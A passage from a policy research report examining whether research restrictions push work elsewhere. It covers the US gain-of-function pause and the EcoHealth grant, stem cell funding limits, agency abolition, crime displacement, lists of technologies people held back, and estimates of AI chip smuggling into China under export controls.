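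From December 2017, a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services had to review any proposal likely to create an enhanced virus that could cause a pandemic. By 2023 it had reviewed only three, according to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, and one of those was a new proposal from 2018, so at most two of the 11 had returned by that route. Others may have resumed in a milder form that did not need the committee's approval, but the government has not published a list.

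The pause was supposed to last 12 months but lasted 38. In late 2024, seven years after it ended, the NIH told Undark that it was not funding any studies that might create an enhanced pandemic virus. This may not show that the pause had a lasting effect, because the Covid-19 pandemic had since made such work politically toxic, and the NIH itself decided which studies fell into that category.

### The EcoHealth grant

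One disputed project continued because the NIH decided that the pause did not cover it. EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, had a five-year NIH grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people, and part of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. A lawsuit by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of this research, made the NIH's internal emails about the grant public. The emails are good evidence of what officials wrote, though the group chose which passages to emphasize in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

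In May 2016 EcoHealth sent the NIH a progress report, a month late, disclosing that the Wuhan laboratory had made two hybrid viruses from different bat coronaviruses related to SARS. The laboratory made them in September 2015, almost a year into the pause. EcoHealth wanted to test whether the hybrids could infect cells and mice carrying human genes, and to make similar hybrids related to MERS.

NIH staff asked EcoHealth why the pause should not apply. Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, replied that the viruses were "SARS-like" rather than SARS, and that the main one had never been shown to infect people. He cited an earlier study as evidence that the hybrids would not be more harmful, and promised to stop and tell the NIH if they turned out to be.

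More than a dozen NIH scientists received Daszak's answers, and few raised any concerns. Linda Lambert, who headed the respiratory diseases branch, agreed that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS experiments but thought his promise to stop was enough. Another official asked, after giving her approval, whether any of the money was going to China, as most of it was. On July 7 the NIH approved the work on condition that the researchers stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as expected. Daszak wrote back that he was happy to hear "our Gain of Function spending pause has been lifted."

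The wording of the pause allowed this decision in two ways. It named particular viruses, so officials could treat a close relative of one of them as outside the rule. It also applied to the results researchers could anticipate rather than the results they got, and the NIH relied largely on the applicant, who wanted the funding, to predict those results.

The forecast was wrong for at least one hybrid. EcoHealth's fifth-year report showed that this hybrid was far more infectious in the mice than the original virus, and at times exceeded the NIH's limit. The Department of Health and Human Services suspended the grant in 2024, partly because EcoHealth had not immediately stopped the experiment and reported the result. In 2025 the department barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years.

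People still dispute whether the NIH broke its own rule in 2016. Daszak and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious disease institute at the time, told Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition. Some scientists agree, arguing that the original virus could already infect human cells. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, calls the approval a "clear violation of the Pause", since the rule covered SARS viruses. The later mouse results do not settle this, because the rule depended on what people could have expected beforehand. The NIH's reading was probably defensible on the wording, but it fits badly with the purpose of the pause, which was to delay risky experiments until someone had assessed them.

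None of this establishes where Covid-19 came from, and neither a laboratory accident nor a natural origin has been proven. U.S. Right to Know itself notes that the viruses in these experiments were too genetically different from the pandemic virus to have produced it. In 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident was the likely source, while the Democratic minority found both that and a natural origin plausible.

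The case also shows how slowly such decisions become public. Even though the NIH is a government agency, it took nine years and a lawsuit before outsiders could read how its staff had applied the pause.

### Whether work moved abroad

The dates don't support the idea that the American pause displaced the Wuhan experiments, although they took place during it. EcoHealth's second annual report was due in April 2016, so the grant must have begun around the middle of 2014, some months before the pause. The partnership was already in place, and nothing in the emails suggests that anyone sent the experiments to China to avoid the restriction. The pause may have made Wuhan more attractive for later experiments, but there is no direct evidence of that.

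Foreign laboratories were also doing this work before 2014. Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam depended partly on NIH money, so the American pause delayed some of his research too, a case of negative leakage.

Many people have predicted that restrictions would drive the work overseas. Shea listed it as a possibility a month after the pause began. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, has more recently worried that virology will shift to countries with looser rules. These are reasonable forecasts from people who know the field, but neither man gives a count of projects that moved.

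Publication counts do not help much either. Undark cites a 2023 review that found researchers with American affiliations contributed roughly half of the published gain-of-function studies. A lot of the work therefore happens elsewhere, but one figure is not enough to tell whether the American share fell after 2014. Most research in this broad category is also uncontroversial work, such as making vaccines or studying drug resistance, which the pause never affected.

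No known study isolates the effect of the pause on where scientists do this research. Such a study would need to compare countries before and after 2014, and compare the paused experiments with similar unpaused virology, much as economists have done for limits on stem cell funding. The small numbers would make this difficult. If the pause removed 11 projects, one replacement abroad would mean a leakage rate of 9%, and five would mean 45%. Researchers would have to identify each replacement and show that it would not have happened anyway, and the enormous growth in coronavirus research after 2020 would obscure any trend.

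### Scientists who left the field

There is better evidence that people in the United States stopped proposing such experiments, although most of it comes from after the pause. In 2023 nearly two dozen virologists told the New York Times about a retreat from sensitive work across their profession. Some had given up because the reviews were slow and secretive.

Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University submitted the 2018 proposal that went to the new committee. He wanted to test whether certain mutations would help a dangerous strain of bird flu spread between ferrets. Expert reviewers recommended the project for funding, and by his account, the committee was satisfied in February 2020 apart from a few clarifications. That summer an NIH official told him by phone that the agency would not fund it, and mentioned the controversy in the news. The NIH said this was because the proposal needed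 more review and had arrived late in the fiscal year. In September 2021 it funded a redesigned version that used a weakened virus and no live animals. Sutton considered this version safer but less informative, and he has stopped proposing gain-of-function experiments.

His project had passed the government's strictest safety review, so the formal rules allowed it, but the political reaction to Covid-19 apparently stopped it. That reaction also affected work that was not gain-of-function research. In 2023, after two senators demanded it, the US Agency for International Development cancelled a $125 million program to collect animal viruses in several countries, though the researchers had not proposed to enhance any. A microbiologist in Peru had to dismiss four scientists.

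Interviews like these can show that a chilling effect exists but not how large it is, because journalists look for people with a story to tell. The small number of committee reviews is also ambiguous. Critics of the research take it as a sign that the NIH sent too few projects for review, while virologists say their colleagues shelved proposals to avoid the process, and both could easily be true.

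### Too weak or too strong

Those who think the restrictions were too weak point mainly to the exceptions. The 2014 pause did not bind private laboratories, and Lipsitch argued in 2017 that it should be extended to them instead of ending. He also found a flaw in the review framework that replaced it, which required scientists to show that no safer method could answer their question. Any applicant could pass this test by asking a narrow enough question, such as whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, which only the dangerous experiment can answer. Ebright objected that the framework did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. The framework was also narrower in practice than it looked, because only the Department of Health and Human Services set up such a review.

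Those who think the restrictions went too far argue that the same mutations can arise in nature, where nothing contains them, and that it is better to know in advance which ones are dangerous. They also object to the delays. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, told Undark that colleagues had halted work for up to six months during reviews, which is hard on graduate students who need to finish their degrees.

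The disagreement is largely about how useful the research is, and experts remain split. For *High Risk Research* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, interviewed eight specialists. Seven thought the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. In the literature they reviewed, the auditors found no outbreak that such research had definitely caused, though one specialist was convinced it had caused Covid-19. If the benefits are as modest as half of these experts believe, even a small chance of starting a pandemic is hard to justify. This argument is strongest for the few experiments that make a virus spread better, and much weaker for the wider field that the restrictions have discouraged.

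### From review to prohibition

American policy has become stricter since the pandemic, but it has not become more predictable.

| Measure | Dates | What it restricted | Privately funded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium | Early 2012 to early 2013 | Experiments on how H5N1 spreads | Relied on consent |
| Funding pause | October 2014 to December 2017 | Enhancing influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Asked to stop |
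| Review framework | From December 2017 | Required review of enhanced viruses that could cause a pandemic | Not covered |
| 2024 policy | Due on May 6, 2025 | Would have widened the reviews | Not covered |
| Executive order and NIH suspension | From May and June 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Not suspended |
| 2026 policy | Due in mid-November 2026 | Bans federal money for seven kinds of experiment | Left to a working group |

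The 2024 policy was one day from taking effect when President Trump signed an executive order on May 5, 2025, requiring officials to revise or replace it. The deadline was 120 days, but the White House science office took 441. In the meantime, the NIH suspended projects, and the Congressional Research Service could not tell which older rules still applied to the remaining projects.

The suspension was broader than the 2014 pause. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Those projects remained on hold after the government released its new policy in July 2026.

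The new policy closes the gaps that allowed the EcoHealth experiments. It covers any pathogen instead of a list of named viruses, and it bars federal money for such research in China. A board outside the funding agency will judge doubtful cases, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also bans funding for attempts to recreate extinct pathogens, such as the 1918 flu virus, and for "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms.

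Broad wording also has problems. Lipsitch, who had wanted tougher rules for years, said this policy could prove too lax or too strict, because scientists cannot easily tell in advance what it forbids. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an official of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

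The policy does not ban funding for biological research that uses AI or is done entirely on a computer. Officials will monitor this research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The 2014 pause also did not cover computer modeling, but models could do much less then.

Privately funded laboratories are still outside the federal ban, and bringing them under it would probably take an act of Congress. States can restrict privately funded research themselves. In 2023 Florida prohibited research likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens, whoever pays for it, and Undark reports that other states have taken steps to restrict such work. But a company can avoid a state's law by moving to another state.

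## Statistical studies and surveys of many restrictions

Nobody has measured how much research moved abroad because of the gain-of-function pause, but economists have tried to measure the effects of a similar American limit on stem cell funding. Other researchers have tracked what became of hundreds of government agencies, and what happened to crime after measures were taken to make it harder to commit. The largest collections are lists of technologies that people held back from, but these are the hardest to learn from because nobody compiled them as a representative sample.

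### Limits on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, in a process that destroyed the embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on existing cell lines, which are self-renewing stocks of cells. Scientists could still create and study new lines with state or private money. The policy was partly a relaxation, since the government had not yet paid for any research on these cells. But the previous administration had invited grant proposals, and scientists had expected more generous terms.

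Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how this affected American research. They took 16 important early papers on the cells from a review that the NIH had published two months before the announcement, and counted separately how often American and foreign papers cited them each year up to 2007. Citations are a rough measure of follow-on research because scientists normally cite the work they build on.

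The American share might have fallen anyway as other countries did more science. To allow for this, the economists also tracked 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. It was another American breakthrough of 1998, and the government put no special limits on funding it. In simplified form, they calculated:

relative US output = (US ÷ foreign citations of the stem cell papers) ÷ (US ÷ foreign citations of the RNA interference papers)

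A value of 1 means that American scientists did as well in stem cells as in RNA interference. From 2002 to 2007 the average was 0.59, a shortfall of 41%, though the paper's abstract gives it as 35 to 40%. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was 21%, and the economists could no longer distinguish it from zero. The margin of error for that year runs from a shortfall of nearly half to a surplus of a fifth, so the result doesn't prove a full recovery.

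The result also depends on the comparison field. The table gives the American shortfall against each of the three that Furman and colleagues tried.

| Comparison | 2001 | 2002–03 | 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | 51% | 59% | 29% |
| Neighboring papers in the same journals | 37% | 46% | 23% |
| Other stem cell research | 28% (not significant) | 36% | None |

The economists think other stem cell research is a poor comparison, because scientists who could not get money for embryonic cells may have switched to adult or animal cells. The objection is fair, but such switching should have raised American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look bigger. The shortfall looks smaller instead, so American scientists may have been falling behind in stem cell research generally, or the controversy may have put people off the whole field.

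Some of the measured effect probably had causes other than the policy, given the timing. Bush announced the policy in August 2001, and the economists allow six months to a year between starting a project and publishing it, so the policy can hardly explain a 51% shortfall in 2001. They attribute that shortfall to uncertainty after the 2000 election. There was already a 36% shortfall in 1999, although the evidence for it is weak.

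Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not give a leakage rate, because it compares American output with foreign output, and leakage changes both. Suppose American and foreign scientists would each have written 100 papers without the policy. If the Americans wrote 59 and the foreigners still wrote 100, relative output would be 0.59, the world would have lost 41 papers, and leakage would be zero. If the Americans instead wrote 74 and the foreigners made up the missing 26 by writing 126, relative output would again be 0.59, but the world would have lost no papers and leakage would be 100%.

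### How American stem cell research recovered

Rich universities recovered fastest. The average shortfall was about 33% at the 25 leading American universities, which had almost caught up within a few years, and 46% at other American institutions. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It had to keep its embryonic cell work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

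Foreign partners also helped. Papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad fell behind in 2001 but not afterward, while papers with only American authors fell behind the most. State grants came too late to start the recovery, which had begun in 2004. New Jersey was the first state to award research grants, in December 2005.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, doubt that the United States had much of a loss to recover from. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference research and higher than the 29% in other stem cell research. Apart from "a brief lag" in the early 2000s, they found no significant effect on total American output. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent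 Stem Cells* also reports no decline in the American contribution.

These findings conflict less than they seem. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on the cells from the first five years after Thomson's discovery. A count that runs to 2010 therefore consists mostly of papers from after the recovery, and an early dip barely affects it. The small number is also a problem for the citation study, which recorded 442 American citations by the end of 2001. Many of these must have come from papers that mentioned the cells without working on them.

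Vakili and colleagues also have better evidence on where the research moved. Five states began funding it in 2005 or 2006, and by 2007 states were providing $250 million. From about that year, output rose quickly in those five states and fell in states that never funded it. American stem cell scientists chose co-authors in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as in countries with strict ones. In the other two fields, the ratio was 1.5.

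The policy had its largest effect on the work it targeted, the derivation of new cell lines, which it barred from federal funding. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the American share of papers on derivation fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005. Over the same years, the American share of papers on turning the cells into other types rose from 25% to 32%. The study included only 94 derivation papers, so a few papers could change the derivation percentages a lot. But the pattern makes sense, because scientists did more of the work that the government would still fund.

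China's and Britain's shares of derivation papers each rose by about 17 percentage points after 2001. Some of that was probably leakage. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which people in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given their countries an opening. But the American share for the whole period up to 2008 was 24%, so it must have recovered strongly after 2005. The restriction seems to have held back the targeted work in the United States for about four years, and the wider field for less time or hardly at all.

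### When governments abolish agencies

Bush's policy left the funding agency in place. Abolishing an agency looks more final, and political scientists have argued for fifty years about how often it happens.

Herbert Kaufman started the debate in 1976 with a book that asked whether government organizations are immortal, and he found that they very nearly were. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that 15% of the American federal agencies of 1923 had disappeared by 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) gives Kaufman's result as 27 of 421, or 6%. Both figures probably describe the same 27 agencies that disappeared. If 27 is 15%, there were about 180 agencies in 1923, and the 421 must include agencies created later.

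Kaufman's method missed any agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, and he admitted that his selection favored continuity. Lewis instead followed 426 agencies created from 1946 on, and 251 of them were gone by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Boin and colleagues found that only 16 of the 63 federal bodies dating from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term still existed in 2007.

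Government agencies do end, but the measured rate depends on what counts as an ending. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) describes two British studies that each covered 23 years. One found that 58% of organizations had ended, and the other found 71%. The study that found 58% counted a change of name as an ending. By that rule, Total Information Awareness would have ended when its prototype was renamed "Basketball".

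Lewis is stricter, but he still counts an agency as dead if it changed its name, its location and some of its functions but its staff kept working. He writes that when agencies end, their functions "are usually transferred to another agency." For example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The same Congress also closed the Bureau of Mines, but in that case most of the agency's functions ended, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months.

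Libgober (2020), in *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability*, avoided the problem of definition by following employees. He used 200 million federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to study what happened to staff after Congress abolished agencies it thought had failed. Compared with similar federal employees, these staff were usually no more likely to leave government, and their pay did not suffer.

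His two main examples had very different outcomes. In 1974 Congress replaced the Commodity Exchange Authority, a much-criticized regulator of futures markets, with a more powerful commission and moved the staff there. According to one commentator, the staff were delighted.

The Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from defense contractors, did close. Its legal authorization lapsed in 1976, but Congress kept funding it, and it operated until the money ran out in March 1979. The defense industry wanted it closed, and thousands of Defense Department employees did related work. The board's opponents in Congress called the closure "mothballing" because they thought they could easily rebuild it in a war.

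Libgober concludes that staff do well when powerful groups support their agency's mission and their skills are hard to replace. Both were true of the people who built Total Information Awareness. But his records cover only federal employees, so they cannot show whether someone who left took the same work to a company or a foreign laboratory. That kind of displacement may be more important for a research program.

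### Crime that does not move

Criminologists have done the most thorough tests of the idea that blocked activity simply moves elsewhere. When a town installs better locks, street lights or cameras, critics often object that thieves will steal somewhere nearby instead.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations of such measures. They could check for displacement in 102 of them, which gave 574 observations. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, they found that crime also fell where the measure did not apply, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits and which amounts to negative leakage.

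When displacement did occur, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about police operations in small areas in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011). They call displacement "far from inevitable" and think diffusion of benefits is more likely.

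The 26% measures how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved, so it is not a leakage rate. A single project could also supply many of the 574 observations. The reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. Evaluators must also have missed some displacement, because checking the neighboring streets will not reveal a burglar who has moved to another city.

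Still, these studies are good evidence against assuming that all blocked activity moves. They are weaker evidence about how much research would move. Many thieves act on an easy opportunity and may not look for another. A scientist has trained for years to do one kind of work, and a company has investors who expect it to continue. Research can also attract outside funders, which thieves don't have, such as the donors and states that rescued American stem cell research. Displacement is therefore probably more common in research than in burglary.

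### Lists of technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas, who wrote *Paths Untaken*, also keeps a longer working list of about 160 candidates, which are technologies that seemed valuable or strategically important but that people delayed, dropped or never built. He calls them candidates because many need further study.

The list is very mixed. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The causes include infighting, cost, fashion and fear of the risks, and it is often hard to tell which mattered most.

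AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has taken a narrower approach in its work on "resisted technological temptations". It looks for technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but pursued much less than one would expect. Its examples include nuclear power and geoengineering.

Only some countries held back from nuclear power. No American utility began building a new reactor between the late 1970s and 2013, but France built most of its reactors in that period, and China later built dozens. Public fear and strict regulation explain only part of the difference, because high costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged American utilities.

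The geoengineering case concerns proposals to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Some estimates put the cost at a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford, yet none has tried it on a large scale. The incentive is weaker than the low cost suggests, because a country that did this would share the benefits with the whole world and take the blame for any bad weather that followed.

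Maas identifies several conditions that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own. The technology took many steps to build, its benefits were uncertain, and nothing along the way could be sold at a profit. A single institution controlled the work, so one decision could end it. In some cases the public also strongly disliked the idea.

The American biological weapons program fits this pattern well, because the Army ran it, it had no product to sell, and the president could close it. Recombinant DNA research fits poorly, because no single institution controlled it and companies soon saw that they could make products with it. Maas thinks these conditions are weak or absent for AI. Profit is probably the biggest difference, since AI companies can sell each new model and use the money to develop the next one.

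### How much the lists prove

Because Maas set out to find cases of restraint, his list can't show how often restraint works. For example, 160 successes would mean a success rate of 80% if there had been 200 attempts, but about 3% if there had been 5,000, and nobody has counted the failures. The list also misses forgotten cases of restraint, which would raise the success rate. It does establish that restraint is possible, and it is a good place to look for the conditions that favor it.

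Many of the entries are also less impressive than they first appear. Smaller bombs could serve every obvious military use of Teller's bomb. In 1963 the United States launched hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals under Project West Ford, which the list counts as an abandoned plan. It didn't continue because communications satellites did the job better. A technology is much easier to give up when it has a good substitute.

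Other technologies were only delayed, including two from the history of AI. Maas suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, may have arrived decades late because early funding and hardware favored a rival approach. In the early 1990s DARPA ended a ten-year program to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

A delay of decades would be a great success for someone who wants only to postpone advanced AI. But nobody in these cases was trying to slow AI down for safety. Researchers and funders backed what looked more promising, and they changed their minds once neural networks started to work. A deliberate pause would have to hold after everyone knew that the technology worked and made money.

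Maas's best reply is that many people at the time thought these technologies were inevitable, however weak the temptation to pursue them looks in hindsight. Nuclear weapons are the strongest example. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but sixty years later only nine did. The weapons plainly worked, and many more countries could have built them.

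This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that a technology cannot be stopped. It is a weaker reason for optimism about any particular attempt, because a list of cases of restraint will naturally include many failed predictions that restraint was impossible. Kennedy's forecast also failed partly because governments acted on the fear behind it. They negotiated a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, sent inspectors to one another's reactors, and offered military protection to allies that might otherwise have built their own bombs.

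## Chip export controls, measured through trade and court records

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, so researchers can already study a compute restriction. Unlike many of the technologies on Maas's list, AI chips clearly work and make a lot of money. They are also easier to trace than ideas or viruses, because someone has to buy, ship and install them. Researchers have used indictments, customs statistics and purchasing records to estimate how many reached China despite the restrictions. The best-known estimate, that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, is not a leakage rate.

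### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, released the first limits on October 7, 2022, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They covered chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, then two years old. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. These chips calculated about as fast as the restricted models but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

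BIS restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license to export them. The US agreed in July to allow sales again, but China then restricted H20 imports.

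In January 2026 BIS loosened its rules on exporting chips like the H200 to China. It had presumed that it would refuse license applications, and it now judges them case by case. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), China can receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the sales must not delay American orders.

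*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimated that the rule could let in up to a million chips. That would give Chinese developers about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. By early March Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s, but it then reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing to approve imports. Its chief executive said it had received the approvals by the middle of the month. China's own government kept American chips out for parts of 2025 and 2026, so the US controls do not explain all of China's shortage.

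Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* reports that BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover providing computing power over the internet. A new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions, according to BIS (2026).

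The rule regulates the supply of chips rather than the rental contract. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license if they know a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centers that already exceed it have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or face limits on future chips.

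Suppliers now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule describes these countries as posing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the United States do not need a license if they file monthly reports. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

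### How Epoch AI counted smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate of chips leaving legal supply chains with an estimate of chips on sale inside China.

For the first, the researchers added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, for a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, though they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia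 counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing chips equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents, and they may not be in China.

Epoch AI then discounts for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and scales up for smuggling that nobody has caught. A simplified version of the sum runs as follows:

- Three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others come to about 191,000.
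- If such reports are 80% accurate, that falls to 153,000.
- If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times as large, or about 610,000.

The full simulation draws random values for each uncertain number many times over, and gives a median of 530,000.

The detection rate affects the estimate most. The simplified calculation gives 1.5 million at a rate of 10% and 191,000 at 80%. Epoch AI based its guess of about 25% partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but no one knows whether chip smugglers are caught as often as tax evaders.

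The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can talk to them. The model assumes between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most of them handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds roughly a fifth for chips that bypass the dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

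Some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Averaging the estimates also narrows the range if one treats their errors as unrelated. The combined range then starts at 290,000, although the separate ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000.

Other published estimates aren't much of a check either. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled chips in total and Epoch AI's count of sellers both started from a model in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. News of the Supermicro case was enough to raise ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

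### Customs and purchasing records

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. In the smuggling cases above, a billion dollars bought between 40,000 and 65,000 H100-equivalents. If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents at that rate, between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's median estimate.

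The pattern is consistent with smuggling, since a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian officials but not Chinese ones. However, countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and some of the servers may have held no restricted chips. The gap probably also includes chips from the court cases, so adding it to the total would count those chips twice.

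C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit in Washington that investigates illicit networks, searched documents for restricted chips mentioned by name. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025.

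Those shipments equal 0.4% of the Malaysian trade gap. This doesn't contradict the larger estimates, because buyers and shippers have a strong reason to leave the names of restricted chips out of their paperwork, and the purchasing records covered only about six months. The documents are good evidence that particular institutions got particular chips, but almost no evidence of the total.

Seizures are small too. In 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to ship American AI chips. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers worth about US$13 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October. The two seizures together equal less than 1% of the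 trade gap for the previous two years.

AI models may also contain evidence of the chips used to train them. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces in Chinese models of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer and faster than the H200. But a model would presumably carry the same traces if a company had trained it on Blackwells rented legally in another country.

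### Rental, Chinese chips and better methods

Smuggling is one of four ways Chinese developers have responded to the controls. The table gives the best available estimate of each, with legal purchases for comparison. All the figures except the first come from ChinaTalk.

| Source of computing power | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Indictments, reporters' interviews with dealers |
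| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data center projects, plus guesses |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and production estimates |
| More efficient methods | None | None | Developers' own accounts |
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Chipmakers' financial filings |

Rental is the largest source and the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk started with data centers in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese companies such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, then added allowances for other regions and undiscovered projects. None of the four big American cloud companies would say how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

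ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. This is not very convincing, because the heavy communication in training is between chips in the same data center, and a slow link to Beijing should hardly affect it.

Chinese developers seem to depend on these chips. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Within weeks BIS was reviewing Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, which was mostly legal at the time.

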